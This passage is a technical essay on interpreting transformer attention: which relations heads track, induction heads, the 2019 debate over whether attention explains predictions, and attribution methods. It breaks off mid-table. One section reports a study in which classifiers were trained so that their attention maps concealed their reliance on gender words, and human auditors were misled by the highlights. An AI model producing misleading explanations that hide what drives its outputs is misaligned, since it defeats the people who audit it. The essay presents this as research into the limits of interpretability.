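The head for direct objects clearly does more than choose a word at a fixed distance. The head for noun modifiers does no better than always choosing the next word. The 99.1% for particles is less impressive than it looks, because particles usually come right after their verb.

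Head 10 in layer 4 was the best head for both noun modifiers and passive auxiliaries. It only matched the fixed offset on noun modifiers but was twice as accurate on passive auxiliaries, so a tie on one relation doesn't prove that a head uses only position.

These accuracies also describe only part of a head's behavior. The 86.8% means that direct objects usually attend most to their verb. The test ignores what all the other words do, so it doesn't show that most of the head's attention connects objects with verbs. Someone who starts from a matrix also needs to know how much of the attention the head gives to ordinary words fits the proposed rule.

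Moving the words is a more direct check. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, followed by a question about one of them. They divided the text into blocks, swapped two blocks at a time, and compared the average attention weight on each block before and after the swap.

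Suppose a head's average weight is 0.03 on the first block and 0.01 on the second. If the two blocks swap text and the weights stay at 0.03 and 0.01, the head follows position. If the weights become 0.01 and 0.03, it follows content. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can do both only if its attention is spread evenly, because a score that depends only on position and also only on content has to be the same for every token.

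Swapping text also changes the vectors that later layers receive, because the words have different neighbours. A head in a later layer might therefore seem to follow neither position nor content.

Other features of the examples can mislead in the same way. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests whether heads that seemed to help models work out the meaning of ambiguous words still did so after changes in position or part of speech. Heads in a model with 410 million parameters were affected much less than those in a model with 14 million. The smaller model's heads may perform some simpler function that happened to help with the original sentences.

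### Heads with several jobs

A head can also pass these checks for one pattern and still do other things. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head in Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied for its role in measuring the width of a line of text. They found that it does three things:

- It links the two tokens of a year. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
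- It links the pieces of other split words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which is the behaviour the earlier work had studied.

Different words can have similar vectors in a head, so the three patterns could still have been a single function. To check, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and plotted their query, key and output vectors along the directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers use such plots to generate hypotheses rather than to prove them, because directions with a lot of variation need not affect the attention scores.

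Only the third behaviour would be easy to see in a word-by-word matrix. Converting tokens to words puts attention within "1776" and "interpretability" on the diagonal.

Even the rule for years was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. A matrix of raw tokens has separate rows for "986" and "987", so it could have shown this cutoff, but only to someone who thought to compare those rows.

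A head with many different-looking patterns may still have only one job. Another head in Haiku 3.5 helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, yet none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were such questions. It also finds the relevant content in dialogues and when the model classifies the sentiment of a text. Its vectors form one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general job, which is to find the content the model is about to repeat. They are not fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

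It is unclear how common mixed heads are. In Oskin's count, the largest of 12 categories held only 23% of the median head's non-sink attention, and only one of the 1,024 heads came close to having a single function. But several of the categories are distance ranges, such as 9 to 16 tokens back. When Oskin merged the 12 categories into four families, 191 heads put nearly all of their attention on nearby tokens. Kadem and Zheng think that heads in larger models each have more functions. They also point out that switching off a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

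### When the word is not what the head responds to

In the head that ranked at the top of both lists, the word for a category attends to the item that doesn't belong, a rule that no ranking would reveal. Luger and colleagues wrote sentences that listed items of one kind with a single exception. In one, "Europe" attended to Zambia, the only country listed that is outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and said all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

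Luger and colleagues measured the similarity between the head's query vectors for countries and its key vectors for cities, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). The average was −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's learned matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

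A list of the highest averages can't show that a head avoids certain pairs. The full matrix might show this, if the row for "France" had lower values for "Lyon" than for "Leeds". But the pattern was far less clear in ordinary text. Some examples didn't involve places, and in others, places from the same region attended to each other.

In one of these texts, about a trip to Zambia, the attention weight from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" was 0.87. The weight fell to 0.08 when Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital.

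The drop from 0.87 to 0.08 overstates the evidence for the rule. The median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so most of the drop happened with almost any other country. The evidence for the rule is the difference between 0.27 and the two Zambian results.

The word "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, appeared earlier in the text. A head in an earlier layer attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and added information about Zambia to the vector at "a". The later head responded partly to that information, not to the word "a" itself.

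An average matrix would add this weight of 0.87 to the cell for "Ivory" and "a", where it would be indistinguishable from attention to the article itself. To find the cause, one would have to check what earlier heads had copied to that position as well as the original text.

### Why the first layer is different

The first layer has no earlier heads to add information, so each vector entering it depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. Word-by-word averages are therefore most informative in this layer.

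In GPT-2, the vector at position $j$ starts as the sum of a fixed vector for the token, $t(w_j)$, and a fixed vector for the position, $p_j$. For a given query, the exponential of the attention score then splits into two factors:

$$e^{s_{ij}} = \underbrace{e^{\,q_i \cdot W_K t(w_j)/\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{token}} \;\times\; \underbrace{e^{\,q_i \cdot W_K p_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{position}}$$

(GPT-2 also normalizes the vectors first, which makes the split approximate.) The softmax divides all these values by the same total. If the token factor is three times as large for "dog" as for "the", then "dog" gets three times the weight of "the" at positions with equal position factors. Other words in the text can shrink both weights but can't change their ratio.

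Most recent models instead rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. In their first layer, the score depends only on the two tokens and the distance between them. A table of scores for every pair of tokens at each distance would then completely describe how a head in that layer computes its scores.

From the second layer on, the ratio between two words can depend on everything that came before them. The averages can still be accurate across the corpus, but they no longer give a rule that holds for individual texts.

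Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested how much such averages capture. They computed the mass per query between the 1,000 most common tokens for every head of GPT-2 and four larger models. They ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how much each head's average output for each query token differed from the output the averages predict.

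They identified the roles of eight heads that fitted the averages closely. All eight are in the first four layers, including four in the first. Four of the eight attend to copies of the current token, and the other four attend to the previous token. However, some early heads fitted poorly. Five of the seven heads with the worst fit are in the second and third layers, where they copy information about position, and one first-layer head had the tenth-worst fit.

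The matrix can fit well without showing the rule that the head follows. If a head always attends to the previous word, its mass per query from "York" to "New" is the share of "York"s that come right after "New". The matrix is then a table of how often words follow each other. It predicts the head's average output well, but it predicts the output on individual texts badly.

### Induction heads

An induction head attends from the current word to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of it. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, the head attends from the second "Mr" to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. This usually takes two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head adds information about "Mr" to the vector at "Dursley". The induction head's query at the second "Mr" then matches that information. If there is no earlier occurrence,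 the head typically attends to the first token.

This rule applies to any word, even one the model has never seen. A word-pair table can't express it, because the right target depends on what came earlier in the text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that words such as "the", "San" and "New" can be followed by many different words even within one text.

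Take three texts that each contain "New" twice. After the first "New" comes "York" in two of the texts and "Orleans" in the third. An induction head attends to the first token at each first "New", and to "York", "York" and "Orleans" at the second. Now imagine a different head that has learned a list of words that often follow "New". It attends to any of them that it finds earlier in the text, and otherwise to the first token. Both heads have the same row for "New":

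| Head | First token | York | Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Head with a learned list | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The two heads would behave differently on a text about an invented town called New Halden. At the second "New", the induction head would attend to the earlier "Halden", and the other head would attend to the first token.

The standard test takes this further by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice. Learned word pairs don't help with random tokens, so a head that still attends to the right token must be using the repetition. Adler and colleagues measured how much attention each GPT-2 head gave to the correct token in the second copy. Three heads, in layers 5, 6 and 7, scored between 0.90 and 0.93. All three were among the 20 heads that fitted the averages worst.

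They also repeated passages of real text. Between the first copy and the second, the departure from the averages grew most for head 1 in layer 5, a known induction head. Vig and Belinkov had noticed that this head focuses on repeated phrases.

Adler and colleagues then ran GPT-2 with the averages in place of its own attention. For each text, they took the pair means for the words present and rescaled them to sum to 1. They also replaced each token's value vector with its average. On ordinary text, this raised the loss by 2.36, so the probability of the correct next token typically fell by a factor of about 10. On sequences that required induction, the loss rose by 9.19, and the probability typically fell by a factor of nearly 10,000.

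Some of this increase in loss comes from averaging the value vectors, so the attention weights don't account for all of it. The averages also contain no word order, and shuffling the earlier words of ordinary text raised the loss by a similar amount, 2.53. In Pythia, a family of models with saved versions from throughout training, the replacement raised the loss by almost nothing during about the first 100 training steps. The increase then grew sharply around the time that induction heads form.

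The practical solution is to sort attention by relation as well as by word. The same pass over the corpus can record how much attention goes to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the query word:

$$\text{induction share} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \;\; \sum_{j \le i:\; w_{j-1} = w_i} A_{ij}$$

Here $Q$ contains only the queries whose word has already occurred in the text. Without this restriction, the result can be very small. In Oskin's novels, attention of this kind made up only 1.7% of the non-sink total. A small share can still matter a lot. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could predict artificial sequences no better than chance when the output of their induction heads was set to zero. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

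A measure based on exact repeats still misses part of what induction heads do. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), these heads weigh each earlier passage by how much of the current context it matches, even if the matching words are not next to each other. Oskin found 107 heads in Mistral-7B that favoured tokens after a one-word match, and 101 of them responded more strongly to longer matches.

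In the middle layers of Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found induction heads that match words by meaning or sound. Some match translations, opposites, or relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle". One matches rhymes. When a line of a poem ended in "gleam", this head attended to the line break after "dream". In an average matrix, that weight would appear in the column for line breaks, where a reader could easily mistake it for attention to a sink.

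## The dispute over attention as explanation

An accurate description of what a head attends to doesn't show that the model's output depended on it. Three papers from 2019 started a long dispute over this, and people still cite them for and against using attention maps as explanations. Their experiments used text classifiers much simpler than today's language models, which limits how far the results apply to an average attention matrix.

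### The models in the experiments

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights mostly fail to explain predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar view by another method, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace. Most of the models had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder. (Half of Serrano and Smith's had two attention layers, but they tested only the last.)

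The encoder turns each word into a vector. A recurrent encoder reads the words one at a time and passes information along as it goes. A BiLSTM, the type that appears most often in this dispute, reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each word can hold information about the entire text. The attention layer then computes one weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the calculation is roughly

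$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t z_t\Big), \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ contains the final layer's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The score $z_t$ is what the final layer would compute from word $t$'s vector alone.

If attention weights explain predictions anywhere, they would probably do so here, because each text has only one set of weights and everything the final layer receives comes through the weighted average.

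### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace first tested whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when someone deletes the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of words:

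$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. A value of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

They tested BiLSTM encoders and also a much simpler "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately. These are some of the average correlations with attention, shown as a range where they differ between predicted classes:

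| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| bAbI 2 (questions on short stories) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| CNN (questions on news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
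| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |

Over all datasets, the correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. Jain and Wallace set the averaging results aside because insights into such simple models are not very useful. But the contrast suggests that the BiLSTM correlations are low because each weight applies to a vector that also contains information about other words, whereas in the averaging model it applies to a single word.

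The low values are also partly due to the measure, because Kendall's $\tau$ counts all pairs of words equally, including pairs that hardly matter. If two methods agree on the five most important words of a 179-word review (the average length in IMDb) and on their order, but order the other 174 at random, the expected $\tau$ is only 0.06. A low correlation in a long text therefore doesn't rule out agreement about the most important words.

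### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times, keeping the encoder's vectors fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the output barely changed, even when a single word had received most of the attention. In one negative film review, the model put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

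They also searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the original ones that still gave nearly the same output. They allowed the output to change by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the original was close to that maximum. In the film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01. They argue that the two attention maps are equally plausible as explanations, yet "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

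The formula above shows why such weights are easy to find. A score of −4.6 gives a probability of 0.01. If the BiLSTM has spread the review's negative tone across the text, "waste" and "was" might both have scores of about −4.6, and any division of the attention between them would give about the same prediction. In a model that processed each word separately, "was" might have a score of 0, and moving all the attention to it would raise the probability to 0.5.

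Different weights can give the same prediction even when the scores differ. The prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores, so a new set of weights only has to sum to 1 and give the same average. With 179 words, these two conditions leave 177 ways to vary the weights independently.

There were exceptions. When the model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace think a few words in those notes were decisive, so giving them less weight lowered the predicted probability of diabetes.

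### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith asked whether large weights identify the vectors that matter to the final layer, regardless of which words those vectors describe. This is a more modest question than the one Jain and Wallace asked. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model still chose the same class. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes.

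In the models with recurrent encoders that attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision in only about 9–14% of cases. It usually affected the output more than removing a random sentence did. When it had less effect, the two sentences tended to have similar attention weights.

Redundancy could explain much of this. If several sentences in a question mention sport, the model can lose any one of them and still choose "Sports", so an unchanged decision doesn't prove that the sentence was irrelevant.

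In their next experiment, they removed items in order of importance until the decision changed, ranking the items once by attention weights and once by gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals in more than half of the test cases. In all 16, it did so at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking. Redundancy can't easily explain this difference, because both rankings were tested on the same redundant texts, so attention was the worse guide to what the final layer's decision depended on.

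The encoder mattered here too. When models attended to single words and had a recurrent encoder, the researchers often had to remove a large share of the words before the decision changed. They had to remove far fewer in models with convolutional encoders, which combine each word with at most two neighbours on either side, and fewer still in models with no encoder. In models with no encoder, attention also ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient often worked better still.

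### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing, but they objected mainly to the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from the shuffled and adversarial weights. The encoder, attention layer and final layer learn together, they argue, so the attention weights can't be changed independently of the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had put new attention weights into a finished model, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

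They also reject the requirement that an explanation be unique. In their words, attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". A set of weights is not false or meaningless just because another set gives the same prediction.

They then ran four tests of their own on LSTM classifiers. To check whether the tasks needed attention at all, they trained models that gave every word the same attention weight. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1.

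| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (single sentences from film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention made almost no difference on the last two datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them. They kept SST as a borderline case.

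The next test measured how much attention varies between eight ordinary models that differed only in their random starting values. On notes from patients without diabetes, the attention maps already differed a lot between models, which makes the adversarial weights for those notes less remarkable. The maps were quite stable on SST.

They also trained complete adversarial models, whose own attention layers produced the unusual weights. For a new model $a$ and the original model $b$, the training loss was

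$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' predicted probabilities. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their attention differs, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. A model can thus reduce its loss by making the same predictions as the original with different attention.

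On IMDb, one adversarial model had an average JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, and an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original model's. On Diabetes, an adversarial model with a JSD of 0.646 had a much lower F1 score than the original, 0.690 against 0.775. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that adversarial attention exists, but that Jain and Wallace's method considerably exaggerated how easy it is to find.

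Finally, they tested whether attention weights would be useful to a simpler model. This model processed each word without any context and combined the words using weights that the researchers supplied:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple model's own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
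| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple model learned. The adversarial weights did much worse on three datasets, and on SST and IMDb they were worse than uniform weights. The exception was Anemia, where the adversarial weights scored 0.932 and the original ones 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a few telltale words identify most positive cases in that dataset, and that the adversarial weights were closer to the original ones than on the other datasets.

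### Which objections succeed

No model had produced Jain and Wallace's weights, so they are weak examples of rival explanations. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's own adversarial models did produce rival weights, at least on IMDb and SST. The shuffling experiment doesn't rely on rival explanations, because it tests whether a prediction depended on which word had which weight. In many texts, the prediction hardly changed when the weights were shuffled.

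Grimsley and colleagues make the related objection that attention weights alone can't be causal explanations, because nobody can change attention while keeping everything else in a network the same. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, describes their argument. The objection seems too strong for these classifiers, because Jain and Wallace kept all of the encoder's vectors fixed, so only the weighted average and the prediction could change. The problem is more serious in a model with many attention layers, where changing one layer also changes the weights in later ones.

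The objection to uniqueness is right in general. If a review contains both "awful" and "waste", and either word alone would be enough for a negative prediction, then two different explanations can be true. But taking a weight of 0.6 on "waste" to mean that the prediction depended on it is a more specific claim. That claim is wrong if moving the weight to other words leaves the prediction unchanged, whether or not explanations have to be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accept this. They consider the uniqueness requirement well defined if an explanation has to describe how the inputs are responsible for the output, and unnecessary if it only has to be plausible.

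The uniform-weight test is a good reason to be careful with the news datasets, but it doesn't support using attention as an explanation. If a task doesn't need learned weights, they are unlikely to explain much. The test is also weak evidence about whether a particular model relies on its weights, since Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the uniform models separately, and the other layers could adapt. Finding that out would require making the weights uniform in a trained model.

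The test with the simple model is the best evidence for attention as explanation. It shows that ordinary training tends to put weight on words that are informative by themselves, but not that the LSTM used those words. The adversarial LSTM for IMDb scored 0.905 with its own weights, while the same weights gave the simple model only 0.700. Presumably the LSTM's encoder had copied useful information into the vectors of uninformative words, and its attention favoured those vectors.

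Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply refutes the claim that attention can never explain anything, but the practical warning still applies. They write that the existence of adversarial attention should "provide pause" to researchers looking for one true, faithful explanation.

The choice of tasks may also have mattered. According to Bibal and colleagues, experiments by Vashishth and colleagues found that changing the attention weights has little effect when a model classifies a single text, but seriously harms performance in translation or when a model compares two sentences. If so, results from film reviews would understate the role of attention. Still, Jain and Wallace's correlations for SNLI, which involves two sentences, were not clearly higher than those for single texts.

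### Models trained to give misleading attention

In Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, the target was a particular use of attention maps: checking whether a model relies on words it shouldn't use, such as "he" and "she" in a hiring tool. They chose a set of words $I$ for each task and added a penalty to the training loss for attending to them:

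$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\Big)$$

The penalty is 0 if these words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1.

One task was to tell physicians from surgeons using short biographies. The researchers had selected the data so that most of the surgeons were men and most of the physicians were women, which made gender words useful for telling them apart. The percentages below show the attention on gender words and the accuracy, with and without the penalty. For BERT, the attention figure comes from the head that gave these words the most attention.

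| Model | Attention, normal | Attention, penalized | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, penalized | Accuracy, gender words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 51.4% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| BiLSTM | 50.3% | under 0.01% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| BERT | 99.7% | under 0.001% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 95.0% |

Gender words add only two or three percentage points of accuracy here, so another task gives clearer evidence. Pruthi and colleagues labelled biographies as male or female based only on their pronouns. A BiLSTM without access to the pronouns was right 63.3% of the time. A BiLSTM with access to them, trained with the penalty, was right 100% of the time while giving the pronouns less than 0.000001% of its attention.

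The method didn't always work. When the task was to classify a film review with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached, the penalty on attention to the review cut the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 61.0%. BERT's accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%. In English-to-German translation, attention to the matching source words fell from 20.6% to 1.1%, but translation quality also fell, from a BLEU score of 24.4 to 20.6. A model with uniform attention scored lower still, at 18.5.

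Pruthi and colleagues found two ways models kept using the words. The BiLSTM passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. On the pronoun task, it was still right more than 99% of the time after the researchers set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero. The model with only word vectors could not do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, and a vector 50 times as long makes up for a weight one-fiftieth the size.

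They also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with normal attention and none with the penalized model, although both models relied on gender. The students rated how well the penalized model's highlights captured the real reasons at 2.67 out of 4, not much below the 3.00 for normal attention.

This shows that a low weight doesn't prove that a model ignores a word. If a company published an average attention matrix in which the columns for "he" and "she" were almost empty, the model could still depend on those words. Ordinary training may not produce such models, though, since the models in the paper needed a penalty designed for the purpose.

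### Attribution methods as an alternative

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that developers who want to know which words influenced a prediction should use input attribution methods, which it calls saliency methods, instead of attention. These methods are designed for that purpose, and most of them follow the whole calculation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step.

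A simple example is gradient × input. For an input vector $x_i$ and model output $f$, the contribution of word $i$ is

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

The gradient alone measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the input changed. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much the actual input contributed. For example, a model that computes $5x_1 + 2x_2$ is more sensitive to $x_1$, but when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$, $x_1$ contributes 0 and $x_2$ contributes 6. Other methods average the gradient over many steps between a neutral input and the real one, pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, or remove each word in turn.

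Ease of computation is not much of an argument for attention, because a gradient takes only one backward pass in addition to the forward pass, and about one line of code. Even in translation, where researchers first used attention maps to match words between languages, Bastings and Filippova report that attribution gives better matches.

They admit that attribution methods also have problems. Some give unintuitive results, and deleting a word can change the output only because the remaining text is unlike the training data. One number per word also can't fully explain a complicated model. They object to using an average attention matrix to rank words by importance, but not to studying what attention heads do, which is the matrix's main use.

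### Whether attribution methods agree with each other

Both the case for attribution and Jain and Wallace's correlation test would be stronger if attribution methods gave similar answers. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared five of them on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention weights of all layers into one score per word. Two of the five methods build directly on two of the others, so one would expect those pairs to agree. These are the ranges of Kendall's $\tau$ for two sets of film reviews:

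| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and an attribution method | 0.11–0.25 | 0.05–0.25 |
| Two attribution methods, neither built on the other | 0.44–0.87 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Two attribution methods, one built on the other | 0.86–0.97 | 0.45–0.55 |

On DistilBERT, attribution methods agreed with each other no better than they agreed with attention. Neely and colleagues therefore advise against evaluating attention by its agreement with these methods. They also question whether there is a single correct ranking of words by importance. If two sentences contradict each other because of one word in each, it is unclear which word should rank higher.

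Their evidence is strong for DistilBERT, but the BiLSTM results support Jain and Wallace more than they suggest. On film reviews, the attribution methods largely agreed with each other but not with attention. That agreement doesn't prove the methods are right, but it makes attention's disagreement with them harder to dismiss. The attribution methods agreed less on tasks with two sentences, even for the BiLSTM.

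Neely and colleagues also show a review for which the average $\tau$ between methods was only 0.01, although nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically". The 179-word example shows the same weakness of $\tau$.

One suggested alternative is to try several methods and have people judge whether the results match their intuition for the case at hand. This can help people choose a convincing explanation, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, human judgement can't show whether an explanation is faithful. For example, participants in Pruthi and colleagues' study found misleading highlights fairly convincing.

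### Later positions

A year after their exchange, Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter jointly wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020). They call it misleading to present attention over the words of a text as an explanation for a prediction, because information mixes between words and a weight therefore doesn't measure the importance of a single word. This only partly reverses Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier position, since the joint paper is about faithful explanations and their earlier defence was partly about plausible ones. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) summarizes their advice from around the same time: test each model and task, and avoid a "one-size-fits-all stance".

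The joint paper's solution restricts what the classifier can read. One model scores the words, and attention weights can serve as the scores. A second step keeps only the highest-scoring part of the text, such as the top 20%, and a separate classifier trains only on these extracts. The extract therefore contains everything the classifier used. However, the method does not show which words within the extract mattered or why the first model selected them, and it cannot explain a model that already exists, because the guarantee applies only to the new classifier.

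In their 2022 review, Bibal and colleagues found no agreement on whether attention explains a model's decisions. Studies used different tasks, models and definitions, and how to evaluate faithfulness remained an open question. The reviewers think attention is still worth improving as an explanation because models learn it anyway. One approach they describe trains the encoder to produce more varied vectors. Removing highly attended words then changes the model's decisions more easily. This fits the view that much of the problem comes from the encoder mixing information between words.

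Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) partly defended attention in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing a word's vector reduces uncertainty about the model's output. In BiLSTM models with additive attention, an older way of computing the scores, vectors with higher attention tended to be more informative. This relationship did not hold when the weights were close together. It was also weaker for the dot-product attention that transformers use, although the classifiers they tested had a single attention layer. A vector can be informative without the model using it, so the results support attention as a guide to useful information more than as evidence of influence on the output.

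Papers from 2025 and 2026 still take different sides. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter that attention gives at least a partial explanation, and checks this by removing the sentences that receive the most attention from legal cases. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) considers an attention layer unlikely to explain anything if the model can do without it, which is the reasoning behind the uniform-weight test. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) accepts that attention guarantees neither faithfulness nor plausibility, and proposes training methods to make it more plausible.

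In October 2026, *CVTA* applied Serrano and Smith's method to a model that predicts several related quantities over time, and concluded that the model's attention is faithful. Part of the evidence is that removing the three least attended variables had almost no effect on the prediction error. This is a weak test because, if the three weights are close to 0, setting them to 0 and rescaling the rest barely changes the weighted average, and so the prediction, in nearly any model. Removing the most attended variables is more informative, and comparing attention with another ranking, as Serrano and Smith did, is more informative still.

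For language models, Dangal and Shakya describe the question as contested and point out that most of the earlier studies used classifiers.

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) shows how much the link between attention and importance can vary, even for one attention mechanism. It studies systems that detect fake speech and compares the attention on each source of information with the effect of intervening on that source. The correlation was 0.62 in one standard test condition and −0.28, not statistically different from zero, in another. The p-values suggest that each correlation rests on only about a dozen data points, so the exact figures are uncertain. The attention maps were numerically stable in both conditions, so their stability did not indicate in which condition they were faithful. Likewise, narrow bootstrap ranges on an average attention matrix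 do not show that the attention reflects importance.

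## Why weight and influence come apart in a transformer

Most of the classifiers in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer. In a transformer language model, a large weight may not mean a large influence for two more reasons. First, a head adds up value vectors, so a token's contribution also depends on the length and direction of its value vector. Second, from the second layer on, the vector at a word's position already holds information from other words. Researchers have proposed corrections for both problems. Some are easy to build into an average matrix, but they don't always predict influence better than the raw weights.

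### The length of the value vector

Since multiplying by a matrix is a linear operation, the output matrix $W_O$ can move inside the sum in the formula for a head's output:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} u_j, \qquad u_j = W_O v_j$$

Each token therefore adds its own vector, $\alpha_{ij} u_j$, to the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of that vector:

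$$c_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij} u_j \rVert = \alpha_{ij} \lVert u_j \rVert$$

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the weight can move outside because it is never negative. Suppose a head puts most of its weight on the first token, which has a short vector:

| Key token | Weight | Length of $u_j$ | Contribution | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
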